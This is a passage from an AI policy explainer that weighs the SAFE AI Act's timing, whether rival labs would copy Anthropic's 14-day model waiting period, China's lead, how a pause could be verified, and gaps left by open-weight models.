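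The SAFE AI Act may also take effect too late. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence without a slowdown is early 2028. Jurkovic therefore recommends pressuring the companies and California's government, and seeking federal action only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If superintelligence is further away, a federal law has much more time to work.

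### Whether other companies would follow

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most about as long as its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and delays its next model by six weeks, the frontier advances six weeks later than it would have, and Anthropic loses half its lead. If a rival is level with Anthropic, the frontier hardly slows and the rival takes the lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In June, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company would change who leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause.

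Amodei replies that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. A White House accord has also recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators for the whole industry, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the reason. Rivals might copy Anthropic in admitting evaluators but not in postponing a model, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

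Amodei accepts that Anthropic's example is more powerful when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then join both the race to be safe and the race to superintelligence, and he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to make this worthwhile. The new measures will test whether rivals follow Anthropic's example. If other companies adopt waiting periods, Anthropic's 14-day wait will have done much more than delay Anthropic. Otherwise, Anthropic will find it increasingly hard to lengthen the wait.

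### China and open models

American laws would not directly bind developers in China. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers further.

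Even so, the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than the lead he describes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the world needs many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. They disagree largely about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

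Any agreement would also need verification. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a country or company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Earlier arms-control agreements relied on inspection methods and trust that took decades to build. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

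Limits on internal use would be even harder to verify abroad than limits on training. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, while the work of agents doing AI research looks much like any other workload in a data centre. It would therefore be more realistic for an international agreement to limit training runs and leave waiting periods for internal use to countries that allow evaluators inside their companies.

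A waiting period cannot apply to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But someone with such a model and only a hundred chips can test few ideas at the scale of a frontier company. Open-weight developers with large data centres are a more serious gap in a waiting period. The best open models come from China, so closing that gap would depend on chip controls or China's cooperation.
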